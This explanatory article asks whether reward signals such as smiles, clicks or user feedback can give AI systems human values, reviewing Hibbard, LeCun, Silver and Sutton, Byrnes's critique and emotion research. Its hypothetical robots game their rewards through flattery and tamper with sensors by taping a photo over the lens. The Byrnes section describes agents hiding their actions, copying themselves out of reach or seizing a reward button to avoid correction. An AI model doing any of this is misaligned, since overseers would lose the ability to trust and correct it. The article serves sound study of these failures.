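# Can Simple Sensory Reward Signals Specify Human Values?

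## What would it mean for a reward signal to specify human values?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a number, the reward signal. The rule that produces this number can be simple, such as one point for a won game or one point for each empty can dropped in a bin. Some researchers have proposed using an equally simple rule to give AI systems good values. The system would earn reward whenever a sensor detected a sign of human contentment, such as a smile, a pleased voice, a thumbs-up or a steady heart rate, and it would learn considerate behavior from that reward. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a version of this idea in 2001. Critics answer that such a system would misread the signal, find easy ways to produce it, take control of it, or finish training with a goal nobody intended.

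### How reinforcement learning works

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, describes the standard framework. An agent (the learner, for instance a robot's control program) interacts with an environment (everything outside the agent) in a series of steps. At each step the agent receives information about the state of the environment and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward and enters a new state. States and actions may be long lists of readings and commands, but the reward is always a single number. The reward function is the rule or program that computes this number.

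The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions: for each situation, it gives the probability of each available action. Training adjusts the policy so as to increase reward over the long run, which usually means the discounted sum of future rewards:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + γ³Rₜ₊₄ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action taken at step t, and the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

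Most systems of this kind also form a learned value estimate (in textbooks, a "value function"), which predicts the discounted sum of rewards that will follow from a given state. A position in the middle of a chess game gives no reward, but it can have a high value estimate because wins tend to follow from it. An agent that plans with these estimates can therefore work towards a reward long before it arrives.

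Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. If they are right, some reward function captures human values, but that function might be long, and it might not be computable from camera images. They also warn that the reward must indicate what the designer really wants. For example, a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because if it were rewarded for capturing pieces, it might find a way to capture them and still lose the game.

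### The appeal of a simple sensor

A sensory reward predicate is a simple test on sensor data, such as "a smile is visible", that serves as a reward function. The test can be yes-or-no or graded. In this example, a trained component called a recogniser classifies whether the camera image contains a smile, and its output determines the reward.

Simple sensory reward signals are attractive partly because they are easy to collect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot whose designers would like to know how happy a user would be with the result after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can do that inspection for every training example, so designers use questions that are easier to answer, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office. A camera can monitor this continuously without the user having to report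 anything.

Frequent readings also make learning easier. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives two reasons why designers often cannot train a system on the real objective: success may be too rare to learn from, or too hard to define precisely. Treating a person well over many years has both problems, while smiles occur every few minutes.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, with winning as its only objective. Dharna and colleagues recount that, over 40 days of training, it rediscovered the corner sequences that human players had refined over thousands of years, then discarded some of them in favour of its own, which leading players now study. If such a simple reward can produce this much skill, a simple reward based on smiles might also produce kindness.

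The analogy with games is imperfect. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that games come with a score or a clear winner, whereas the objective of a real-world task is available only indirectly, through the user's intentions. Winning is the objective in Go, but a smile is only evidence, often good evidence, that helping someone worked. It is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for human utility, meaning how good an outcome is by human values.

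### Three senses of "specify"

In the weakest sense, a reward signal specifies human values if it gives better outcomes higher rewards in the situations its designers have considered.

In a more demanding sense, a reward signal specifies human values only if its ranking stays correct while a capable system is trying to increase the signal. This is harder to achieve because of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that usually uses more bleach when it does more cleaning, so bleach consumption is a fair measure of its work. If the robot is rewarded for bleach consumption, it can earn the reward without cleaning by pouring bleach down the drain.

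In the most demanding sense, a reward signal specifies human values only if training on it leaves the system with the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) attributes a goal to a system when its behaviour in some setting can be viewed as performing a particular task well, which need not imply an inner desire. Even a flawless reward function does not guarantee the right goal, because it scores behaviour only in the situations that come up during training. Two versions of a system can score equally well in those situations and behave quite differently in others. Which version emerges depends on the learning method's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random numbers training starts from.

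Leike and colleagues give a short proof that some reward function would rank conduct correctly. Their function gives a reward if and only if the agent's history belongs to the set of all histories in which it behaves well, so any policy that maximises the reward behaves well. The proof doesn't help a designer, who would already need to know which histories are good. Amodei and colleagues note that, for agents that see the world only through sensors, some function of the agent's actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but it often involves such complicated long-term dependencies that nobody could use it in practice. The dispute over smiles is therefore about whether a simple test on sensor data can do what these complicated functions do by definition.

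For a sensory reward predicate to succeed in all three senses, four conditions must hold:

1. The signal tracks what people value.
2. The recogniser responds to the intended thing in new cases.
3. Both of these hold when the signal is maximised.
4. The trained system pursues what its designers intended.

Conditions 1 and 2 together give a correct ranking in ordinary use, and condition 3 extends it to a system searching for more reward. Condition 4 concerns the policy that training produces, and it can fail even when the reward function is perfect.

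### A robot that earns points for smiles

Suppose a household robot lives with one person and earns 1 point for each minute in which its camera detects a smile. In a given hour, it can help the person with whatever needs doing, flatter them constantly, or tape a photograph of a smiling face over its own lens.

| What the robot does for an hour | Reward (smile points) | Human utility |
|---|---|---|
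| Helps | 10 | 10 |
| Flatters constantly | 20 | 4 |
| Tapes a photograph over the lens | 60 | 0 |

The utility figures are stipulated values for how good the hour really was for the person. No instrument measures this; if one did, the designers would use it instead of smiles. Having only one person in the house also avoids the question of whose values should count, which Leike and colleagues set aside too.

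The reward ranks the three options in the reverse order of their utility, so a robot that maximises its points chooses the one with no utility.

Flattery breaks condition 1. An hour of compliments produces more smiling than an hour of help but does the person less good. A better camera would not fix this, because the smiles are real and the camera already reads them correctly. The photograph breaks condition 2, because the designers meant the recogniser to respond to a person, who may have left the room, and it is responding to a picture. The designers would have to fix both problems. If the recogniser could tell a photograph from a face, the photograph would lose its 60 points, but flattery would then score highest, with 20. If the designers instead stopped rewarding flattery and left the recogniser alone, the photograph would still score highest.

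Condition 3 explains why the designers might miss all this. Suppose the robot at first knows only ordinary chores. Making tea earns 3 points and is worth 3, mending a lamp earns 6 and is worth 6, and a full hour of varied help earns 10 and is worth 10. Every check the designers run on this robot shows that reward equals utility. Later the robot becomes capable enough to discover compliments and sticky tape. The reward function hasn't changed, but the robot now has more options, and the highest-scoring one is worthless.

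The discount rate affects which failure occurs. Suppose that taping up the photograph takes five minutes, during which the robot earns nothing, and that the smiles from helping and flattery are spread evenly over time. If each option continues indefinitely, its discounted sum, with γ applied per minute, is:

- helping: (1/6) ÷ (1 − γ)
- flattery: (1/3) ÷ (1 − γ)
- photograph: γ⁵ ÷ (1 − γ)

The photograph earns more total discounted reward than flattery when γ⁵ is greater than 1/3, that is, when γ is above about 0.80. At γ = 0.99, the totals are roughly 17 for helping, 33 for flattery and 95 for the photograph. Below 0.80, the five lost minutes outweigh the photograph's later reward, and flattery earns more. Helping does not earn the most at any value of γ, so a designer who made the robot short-sighted would only replace the photograph with flattery, which is also a failure.

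None of the rows in the table violates condition 4, so it needs a separate example. Suppose the designers somehow correct the reward so that helping earns 10 points, flattery 4 and the photograph 0. They then train the robot in a home where helping nearly always means cooking. "Help this person" and "cook for this person" earn almost the same reward throughout training, so the robot may learn either goal. After training, the designers move it to a house where someone has fallen and needs a doctor. If it learned the second goal, it cooks dinner instead of getting a doctor.

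### Names for the failures

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is getting high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Examples include flattery, the photograph, and the cleaning robot in Amodei and colleagues that is rewarded for seeing no mess and closes its eyes. Theorems about maximising proxies build on a mathematical version of this idea. Under the definition reported in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a proxy is "hackable" if it ranks some policy above one that is truly better. The smile robot's table contains three such pairs. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree.

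Reward tampering is raising reward by interfering with the sensor, the reward function or the person giving feedback. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a trick much like the photograph. An imaginary agent earns reward for the diamonds it can see in a goal area, and it can add fake diamonds to its own view, as if taping pictures to its camera lens. The household robot would be tampering with its reward function if it rewrote the program to award 1,000 points a minute whatever the camera records.

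In Sutton and Barto's textbook, reward is computed outside the agent, which cannot change that computation at will. This is not guaranteed for a real robot, because its reward has to come from a physical device, as Amodei and colleagues observe, and a sufficiently capable agent might tamper with that device.

Tampering is harder to distinguish from other reward hacking when a person is part of the reward process. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to collect more "likes". They would count this as tampering if the hypothesis is true and the algorithms' intended task is to serve useful content. An occasional compliment from the robot hardly seems to count as tampering, but a year of flattery that changed what the person smiles at might.

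Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that fits the rewards seen in training but differs from the intended goal in new situations. The cooking robot is an example. Shah and colleagues use the term only for systems that remain competent. A robot that got stuck in the doorway of the new house would have failed to generalise, but it would not be pursuing a wrong goal. It would usually do less damage than a robot that competently pursued a wrong goal.

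*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a faulty reward and a misgeneralised goal can occur together. The combination could even turn out well. If a robot trained on smile points lived in a home where only real help ever produced a smile, it might learn to help, and keep helping even after it worked out that the tape and the photograph could also earn it points.

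## Who has proposed it, and how would it work?

Hibbard would reward a machine for signs of human happiness. The AI researcher Yann LeCun would give it a set of built-in drives, including pleasure at human joy. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton would reward it based on measurements such as heart rate and exam results. The user's satisfaction would determine which measurements count.

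### Hibbard's innate values

Hibbard published his two-stage proposal in 2001 in a short article called *Super-Intelligent Machines*. Engineers first build relatively simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers can test this recogniser while it is still part of a simple machine. In the second stage, they hard-wire it into much more capable machines. Hibbard's slide *What is This Thing Called Love?* calls the result the machines' "innate emotional values". The capable machines gain reward when people are happy, lose it when people are unhappy, and learn everything else by trial and error.

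Hibbard wanted intelligent machines to learn to forecast human happiness and quality of life, as investors already use learning machines to forecast stock prices, and to value actions by those forecasts. A machine that responded only to current expressions would miss long-term benefits. For example, a child cries at a vaccination but does not smile years later because it avoided measles. Happiness forecasts can be checked against later faces and voices. Quality-of-life forecasts are harder to check because no expression reliably shows quality of life, and the slide does not name a sensor that would.

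Hibbard also ruled out using a single value for average human happiness, because it would reward killing unhappy people. Suppose three people score 8, 7 and 3. Their average is 6, and if the third person dies, the average rises to 7.5. Adding the scores instead of averaging them fixes this case, since the total falls from 18 to 15. But Hibbard's machine loses reward when someone is unhappy, so a miserable person's score can be negative. With scores of 8, 7 and −3, the third person's death raises the total from 12 to 15.

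Hibbard wanted the machine to value each person separately, "like a mother who values every child", and to leave people alone when they want that. The separate values must still be combined into a single reward that scores a death below even a very unhappy life. The slide states the aim but gives no formula.

In 2004 Hibbard changed the recogniser. Hibbard (2006) quotes the passage in an email to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had suggested that the machine might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. A fixed recogniser could come from supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. Hibbard thought this unsafe in a world that intelligent machines would themselves be changing, so he proposed two sets of learning processes that run side by side:

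- One set learns to recognise humans and their happiness. Its reward is agreement from the people it currently recognises as human.
- The other set learns how to act in the world. Its reward is human happiness, as judged by the first set.

Hibbard compared this to how people keep learning to read one another's expressions throughout their lives. The design helps with condition 2, that the recogniser responds to the intended thing in new cases, because people can correct its mistakes. But it is also circular, because only people the recogniser already recognises can correct it, so anyone it wrongly leaves out has no say in being included. The processes that act in the world can also affect the people whose agreement trains the recogniser. For example, if a machine persuaded everyone to call a drugged stupor happiness, it would have changed its own reward function by legitimate means.

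Hibbard replied to the objection that a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiling faces. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human observer, and that such a recogniser would not mistake a molecular picture for a person. He later conceded a different point, that an agent might take control of its reward signal.

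### LeCun's intrinsic cost

LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta when he wrote *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a design for an agent that plans using a learned model of the world. The agent minimises a cost, which is equivalent to maximising a reward with the opposite sign. LeCun likens the cost to discomfort.

Two modules compute the agent's cost. The intrinsic cost module is hard-wired, and training never changes it. It measures how uncomfortable a state is for the agent. The critic is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost, so it serves as a learned value estimate. To choose what to do, the agent uses its world model to predict the states that a sequence of actions would lead to, and adds up the intrinsic cost and the critic's prediction for those states. It then searches for the sequence with the lowest total.

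LeCun suggests several drives that designers might build into the intrinsic cost. A legged robot could feel good when it stands up, when its battery is full or when it meets something new, and bad when it is close to a fire. It could also feel good when it perceives joy in nearby humans, which LeCun includes to motivate empathy. This last drive is close to Hibbard's signal, but because it is one term among many, someone also has to decide how much weight to give it relative to the others, such as keeping the battery full.

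Hard-wiring the drives prevents training from removing them, but the critic still learns from experience and can be wrong about new situations. An agent could therefore have exactly the drives its designers chose and still act on a wrong prediction of what would satisfy those drives.

LeCun has since developed the idea under the name "objective-driven AI". Such a system would act only by finding ways to complete its given task, subject to hard-wired guardrails. In August 2025 he named empathy and submission to humans as two of these guardrails. He said there would also be many simpler ones, such as not running people over, and compared them all to animal instincts. Unlike a term in a sum, a strict guardrail can't be outweighed by success at the task. But the designers still have to write or train a test for whether the machine is being empathetic. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start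 AMI Labs, a company that builds systems around world models.

### Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, begin by criticizing how developers train language models. Typically an expert decides whether a model's answer is good, or picks the best of several answers. For example, the expert judges a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement", and they argue that it limits performance because a system cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

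They would replace it with grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. A health assistant's reward could combine resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels. A language tutor could earn reward from exam results, and a scientific agent working on global warming from carbon dioxide measurements. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting whether a cake they ate was tasty, which is different from an expert's opinion of the recipe. Silver and Sutton's long list of possible signals includes profit, hunger, "likes", and pleasure and pain.

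The distinction between grounded and prejudged rewards is useful because grounding removes the errors of a judge who has to guess at consequences. But a grounded reward doesn't necessarily track human utility, since the consequence it measures may not be the one that matters. Likes and the smiles in the household robot example, for instance, are both grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense.

Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn from one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, and to accept short-term losses for long-term gains. A health assistant, for example, would have a world model to predict how recommending a gym or a health podcast would change the user's heart rate, sleep and future conversation. This resembles Hibbard's idea of forecasting happiness, with heart rate and sleep in place of expressions.

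Silver and Sutton connect the plan to "Reward is enough", a hypothesis they published in 2021 with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. The hypothesis is that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward. They argue that even a simple goal requires many skills in a complex environment. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to find nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with other squirrels.

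The hypothesis is about abilities, though it is sometimes taken as support for the idea that simple rewards can produce good values. An agent that earns money from customers may well learn to understand their feelings, because that helps it sell. Whether it uses that understanding for the customers' benefit depends on what earns it the most money. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that pursuing a single signal does not, on the face of it, produce a general-purpose AI that users can steer. Their two-level scheme is meant to address this problem.

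### Two levels of optimisation

In the scheme, the reward function is itself a neural network that takes as input the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. When a user types "improve my fitness", the network might return a function of heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. When the user asks for help learning Spanish, it might return Spanish exam results. The user also occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network.

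The lower level of optimisation is the agent's ordinary learning under the current reward function. The upper level changes the reward function so that the resulting policy pleases the user more. If w stands for the adjustable settings of the reward function, the two levels are:

- lower level: π(w) = the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards under settings w
- upper level: w* = the settings for which the user is most satisfied with π(w)

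This design is attractive because the lower level can learn from a reading every minute while the upper level needs only an occasional comment, so "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning".

A simplified fitness example with invented numbers shows the scheme working. The example leaves out heart rate, and the reward is steps in thousands plus a weight times the hours of sleep. The agent is choosing between two plans for its user.

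| Plan | Steps (thousands) | Sleep (hours) | Reward if sleep has weight 1 | Reward if sleep has weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long walks late at night | 14 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 30.5 |
| Daytime walks and early nights | 9 | 8 | 17 | 33 |

At first, sleep has weight 1, and the agent recommends the late walks. After a week, the user reports being exhausted, so the upper level raises the weight on sleep to 3, and the agent switches to daytime walks. Nobody had to know the right weight in advance or explain what was wrong with the first plan.

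Silver and Sutton argue that the same process would make advanced AI safer. Their example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and uses up the whole Earth doing it. In their scheme, signs of human concern would cause the reward function to change before that happened. Silver said on DeepMind's podcast that if a system's overall goal is to support human well-being, and it understands people's "distress signals and their happiness signals", it would choose a different combination of rewards once the paperclips began to upset people. He added that he did not want to claim "that we have the answers".

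This remark brings Silver close to Hibbard. The lower level uses exam results and heart rates, but the upper level uses human contentment, as shown by what people say and how they react. According to a footnote in the chapter, human feedback can also be viewed as the single reward function for the whole system, with the grounded signals as a means of maximising it. On that view, the resemblance is even closer, and the four conditions apply to the feedback as much as to a smile.

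### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on reinforcement learning agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn from experience. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that their plan for controlling it would fail.

He first considers the lower level by itself. A fitness agent could raise its reward by forcing the user to exercise forever under threat of death. If the reward depends on steps counted by a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and if it depends on sleep, the agent could drug the user. A Spanish tutor could bribe whoever runs the exam. Adding feedback or distress signals to the reward creates another target, since the agent could force people to give good feedback or alter them so that they show less distress.

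For the upper level, Byrnes imagines a reward function with 100 adjustable coefficients, one for each real-world measurement. A user adjusts them by pressing a "good" or a "bad" button. Byrnes calls the space of possible settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and writes that a clever way of choosing between settings doesn't help if every one of them leads to dangerous behaviour.

Extending the fitness example shows what he means. Suppose the agent discovers the paint shaker, which registers 100,000 steps while the user sleeps for 8 hours. With weight 3 on sleep, this plan earns 124, against 33 for the daytime walks. Changing the weight on sleep cannot help, because both plans include 8 hours of it. If the upper level sets the weight on steps to zero, only sleep counts, and sedating the user for 14 hours earns more than a normal night. A negative weight on steps would reward keeping the user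 in bed. As long as the shaker and the sedative are available, no choice of the two weights makes the sensible plan the best one.

Silver and Sutton have an answer to this version of the argument. Their reward function is a neural network with access to the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, so it could do more than add up weighted readings. It might learn to give no credit for steps taken by a paint shaker. Byrnes acknowledges that the chapter is vague and that his reading of it may be wrong. Leike and colleagues also proved that some reward function rewards only good behaviour, so not every conceivable reward function is unsafe. Byrnes thinks that a safe one probably exists, but he claims that nobody knows how to write it. He invites Silver and Sutton to propose one so that he can show how an agent would game it. This challenge is not a proof, but it reasonably puts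 the burden on the designer, who needs some reason to think that the upper level can find a safe reward function before relying on it to do so.

The two sides also disagree about how long trial and error will keep working. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice a bad reward function and correct it "incrementally". Byrnes accepts that this works today: developers train an agent, see what goes wrong, switch it off, change the reward and try again. He expects this loop to keep producing impressive and profitable systems for some time, but to stop working once an agent plans well enough to treat the correction as an obstacle. An agent that expects its user to change its reward function can hide what it is doing or copy itself somewhere out of reach, so by the time the user objects, it may be too late to correct it.

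The world model in Silver and Sutton's proposal makes this more plausible. A health assistant that can predict its user's future conversation can also predict the user's complaints. It could use the prediction to avoid upsetting the user, as Silver hopes, or to hide whatever the user would complain about. Its choice depends on its goal, so the upper level cannot be relied on to fix a bad goal the agent already has. Limiting the agent to short-term rewards would reduce the danger, as Byrnes notes, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

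Byrnes expects the resulting agent to be indifferent to people and to cooperate only while cooperation benefits it, because its reward function would lack the social drives that he thinks make most humans care about one another. The snake pit argument does not require a claim this strong, because an agent with some real concern for its user could still end up with a badly chosen reward for steps.

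### Replies, and what Silver and Sutton are building

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X on 25 April 2025, and Byrnes responded with a thread. A longer exchange took place in the comments under Byrnes's essay. One reader argued there that reward hacking would limit an AI's abilities as well as its safety. An agent that learns to write convincing but worthless research papers is not much use, the reader reasoned, so developers would have to solve the problem before they could build anything very powerful.

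Byrnes answered with the example of a reward button. Suppose a person tells an AI to earn a billion dollars, and presses the button only after waiting and checking that the money is really there. A capable agent would learn to do the job properly, because faking it would bring no reward. He compares this to controlling someone through their supply of an addictive drug. This control works until the agent can seize the button. If he is right, commercial pressure would fix the failures that customers can see, such as the paint shaker, but would do much less about an agent that behaves well only because it cannot yet reach the button.

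Both Silver and Sutton now have companies that aim to build agents of the kind they described. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that it chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing infrastructure.

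Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two say they want to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent must constantly update its approximations of it. They aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

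Silver and Sutton's chapter is more cautious about safety than its critics sometimes suggest. Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase certain risks. Agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and agents that no longer think in human terms may be harder to interpret. They also see three safety benefits. The agent can notice and respond to human distress, its reward function can be adjusted, and the physical world limits how fast it can move, since a drug trial takes time however clever its designer is. They still write that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". The slowness of the physical world does apply to drug trials, but it would do little to slow an agent that only writes software.

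Silver and Sutton differ in how much they worry about AI. According to Byrnes, Silver supported the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sutton told a Shanghai conference in September 2025 that fear of AI is "exaggerated" and stoked by people who benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). He has also questioned whether specifying human values should always be the aim. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat describes a 2023 event where Sutton argued that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy.

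## Do smiles, reactions and clicks track what people value?

Hibbard's happy faces, LeCun's perceived joy and the user feedback in Silver and Sutton's scheme all depend on condition 1, that the signal tracks what people value. A smile meets this condition only if it indicates that a person is happy and happiness indicates that things are going well for them. Psychologists have measured the link between smiles and happiness many times, but whether happiness is all that matters is largely a philosophical question.

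### How often happy people smile

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on six emotions, including happiness. It assessed how reliable each facial expression is (how often it appears when someone has the emotion) and how specific it is (how rarely it appears otherwise). A reward function needs both. If smiles are unreliable, the machine gets no reward for much of the happiness it causes, and if they are unspecific, it gets rewarded for things other than happiness.

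To assess reliability, Barrett and colleagues used a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by the psychologists Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols. The version they used covered 76 studies and 4,487 participants. On average, the expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measured emotion was 0.31, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

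In the published version of *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), Durán and Fernández-Dols report a co-occurrence of 0.13 between emotions and their complete predicted expressions, or 0.23 when partial expressions also count. The correlation for intensity was 0.30. All three figures are averages over six emotions, and the link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions.

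In *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They noted that the association is larger than 76% of the meta-analytic effects reported in personality and social psychology. They also objected that the main analyses left out studies of amusement and studies that follow the same person across several occasions. They expected that including these studies would strengthen the result.

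Much of this dispute is about how to describe a correlation of 0.3. It is a substantial effect for a psychologist who wants to know whether faces and feelings are connected at all. A reward function needs a stronger correlation because it uses every reading of a face as a score. At 0.3, differences in expression account for only about 9% of the variation in feeling (0.3 squared), so many of those scores could be wrong.

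The objection about repeated measurements matters more for a household robot, which would watch the same person every day. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a 2024 study of competitive tennis, supports it. Within the same player, positive feeling and positive expression after a won point had a correlation of 0.58. Each additional step on the scale of felt intensity nearly doubled the odds that two independent coders would both see a positive expression. But winning a point is a public triumph, and quiet contentment at home may show less.

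Joy also seems easier to see than some other emotions. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) recorded 148 Korean adults watching video clips alone. Facial expressions matched reported joy well in both sexes, but matched reported sadness weakly or not at all. Women, however, showed stronger positive expressions than men who reported similar joy. A machine rewarded for total smile intensity would therefore get more reward for pleasing a woman than for pleasing a man just as much.

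### Averaging many faces

Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collected 45,231 recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos and used them to predict the average feeling that each video produced. Predictions from one person's reaction correlated with the reported feelings at 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. Predictions from the averaged reactions of many viewers correlated at 0.70 and 0.80, respectively.

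The improvement comes from cancelling out individual differences. If s is the share of the relevant variation that a single reaction captures, the share captured by the average of N reactions is:

Ns ÷ (1 + (N − 1)s)

Cowen and colleagues estimated s at 0.145 in the United States, so ten viewers would capture about 63%. They estimated it at 0.031 in Japan, so ten viewers would capture about 24%.

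These results are encouraging for predicting which of two films pleases audiences more. They are less useful to a robot judging one person, whose feelings may differ from the average. Averaging also doesn't remove systematic differences between cultures. Expressions of joy were much more intense in North America and Europe than in Japan, so a fixed threshold for smiles would undercount happy Japanese people. Adjusting for each country's usual intensity greatly improved predictions across the two cultures. Faces were probably more informative in this study than they usually are, because participants were instructed to use them expressively.

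### Smiles without happiness, and happiness without smiles

Specificity is harder to assess because most studies do not report how often an expression appears without its emotion. Barrett and colleagues note that people can deliberately produce a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, when they are not happy, despite its reputation as the sign of real happiness. They also describe two field studies of judo, in which only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winning fighters gave a Duchenne smile. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than reported happiness did.

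A robot rewarded for smiles could earn that reward from angry or frustrated people as well as happy ones. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, a 2025 experiment, speakers reported the most anger in the condition meant to make them angry and the most joy in the one meant to make them joyful. But software found no significant difference between the two conditions in how much joy the speakers' faces showed. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* cites an earlier experiment in which a frustrating task and a delightful one both made people smile.

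Many positive emotions have little to do with smiling. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) asked 163 Dutch speakers to recount times they had felt each of 22 positive emotions, such as pride, relief and awe. Smiling was a distinctive feature of eight. Nine others had expressions that did not significantly involve smiling, such as a turn of the head for interest and a raised chin for determination. The remaining five, including admiration, had no specific facial action. The analysis compared the emotions with one another, so people may still smile sometimes when interested. But a tutor rewarded for smiles would have a reason to choose jokes over an absorbing problem.

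This is partly because people regulate what they show. *How and Why Emotions are Expressed* (Nikolic, Kret and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 49 neuroscience articles which concluded that felt and expressed emotion are at least partly separable. Body sensors do not solve the problem, because according to Barrett and colleagues, no set of changes in heart rate, breathing or sweating reliably identifies a particular emotion. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. A health assistant can still use heart rate as evidence about fitness.

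### What clicks measure

Clicks and reactions are easier to record than facial expressions, and people produce them by choice, but someone can click on a post without being glad to have seen it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how closely engagement on Twitter matched what users said they wanted. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering.

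In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts they followed. They showed each user these tweets in random order and asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one.

The algorithm's tweets scored slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of the answers), but its political tweets scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so extra time did not mean that users wanted its political tweets. The algorithm's selection also made readers angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and a little happier, by 0.12, so a sensor that measured only happiness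 would have registered an improvement.

The algorithm was already choosing tweets for their predicted engagement, so this is not a pure test of condition 1. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Stated preferences also have faults. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see, the selection became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it included fewer tweets from the other political side. Tweets hostile to that side stayed about as common. A person might value hearing from opponents in general and still reject each of their tweets.

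### Facebook's five-point reactions

From 2017, Facebook's ranking formula counted each emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") as five likes, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Other things being equal, a post with 30 angry reactions, worth 150 likes, would outrank a post with 100 likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so showed that the post had made a stronger emotional impression, Nieman Lab (2021) reports.

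People can react strongly to content they dislike. Mark Zuckerberg had suggested that people could use the angry reaction to show dislike. Canal Meio, a Brazilian news outlet, reproduces an internal warning that Facebook still gave that reaction four times the weight of a "less ambiguous" like when choosing what to show users more of. Facebook later reduced the weight of all the reactions, and in September 2020 it cut the weight of "angry" to zero. The Washington Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, with no loss of activity on the site.

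Critics thought the coverage overemphasized anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* stressed that the extra weight applied to all five new reactions. Reason noted that users clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times, so the formula gave far more total weight to love. This correction is fair, and it suggests that reactions usually signaled approval. But the formula still gave a positive score to a reaction that some people used to object, and it did so most often on the posts that made people angry.

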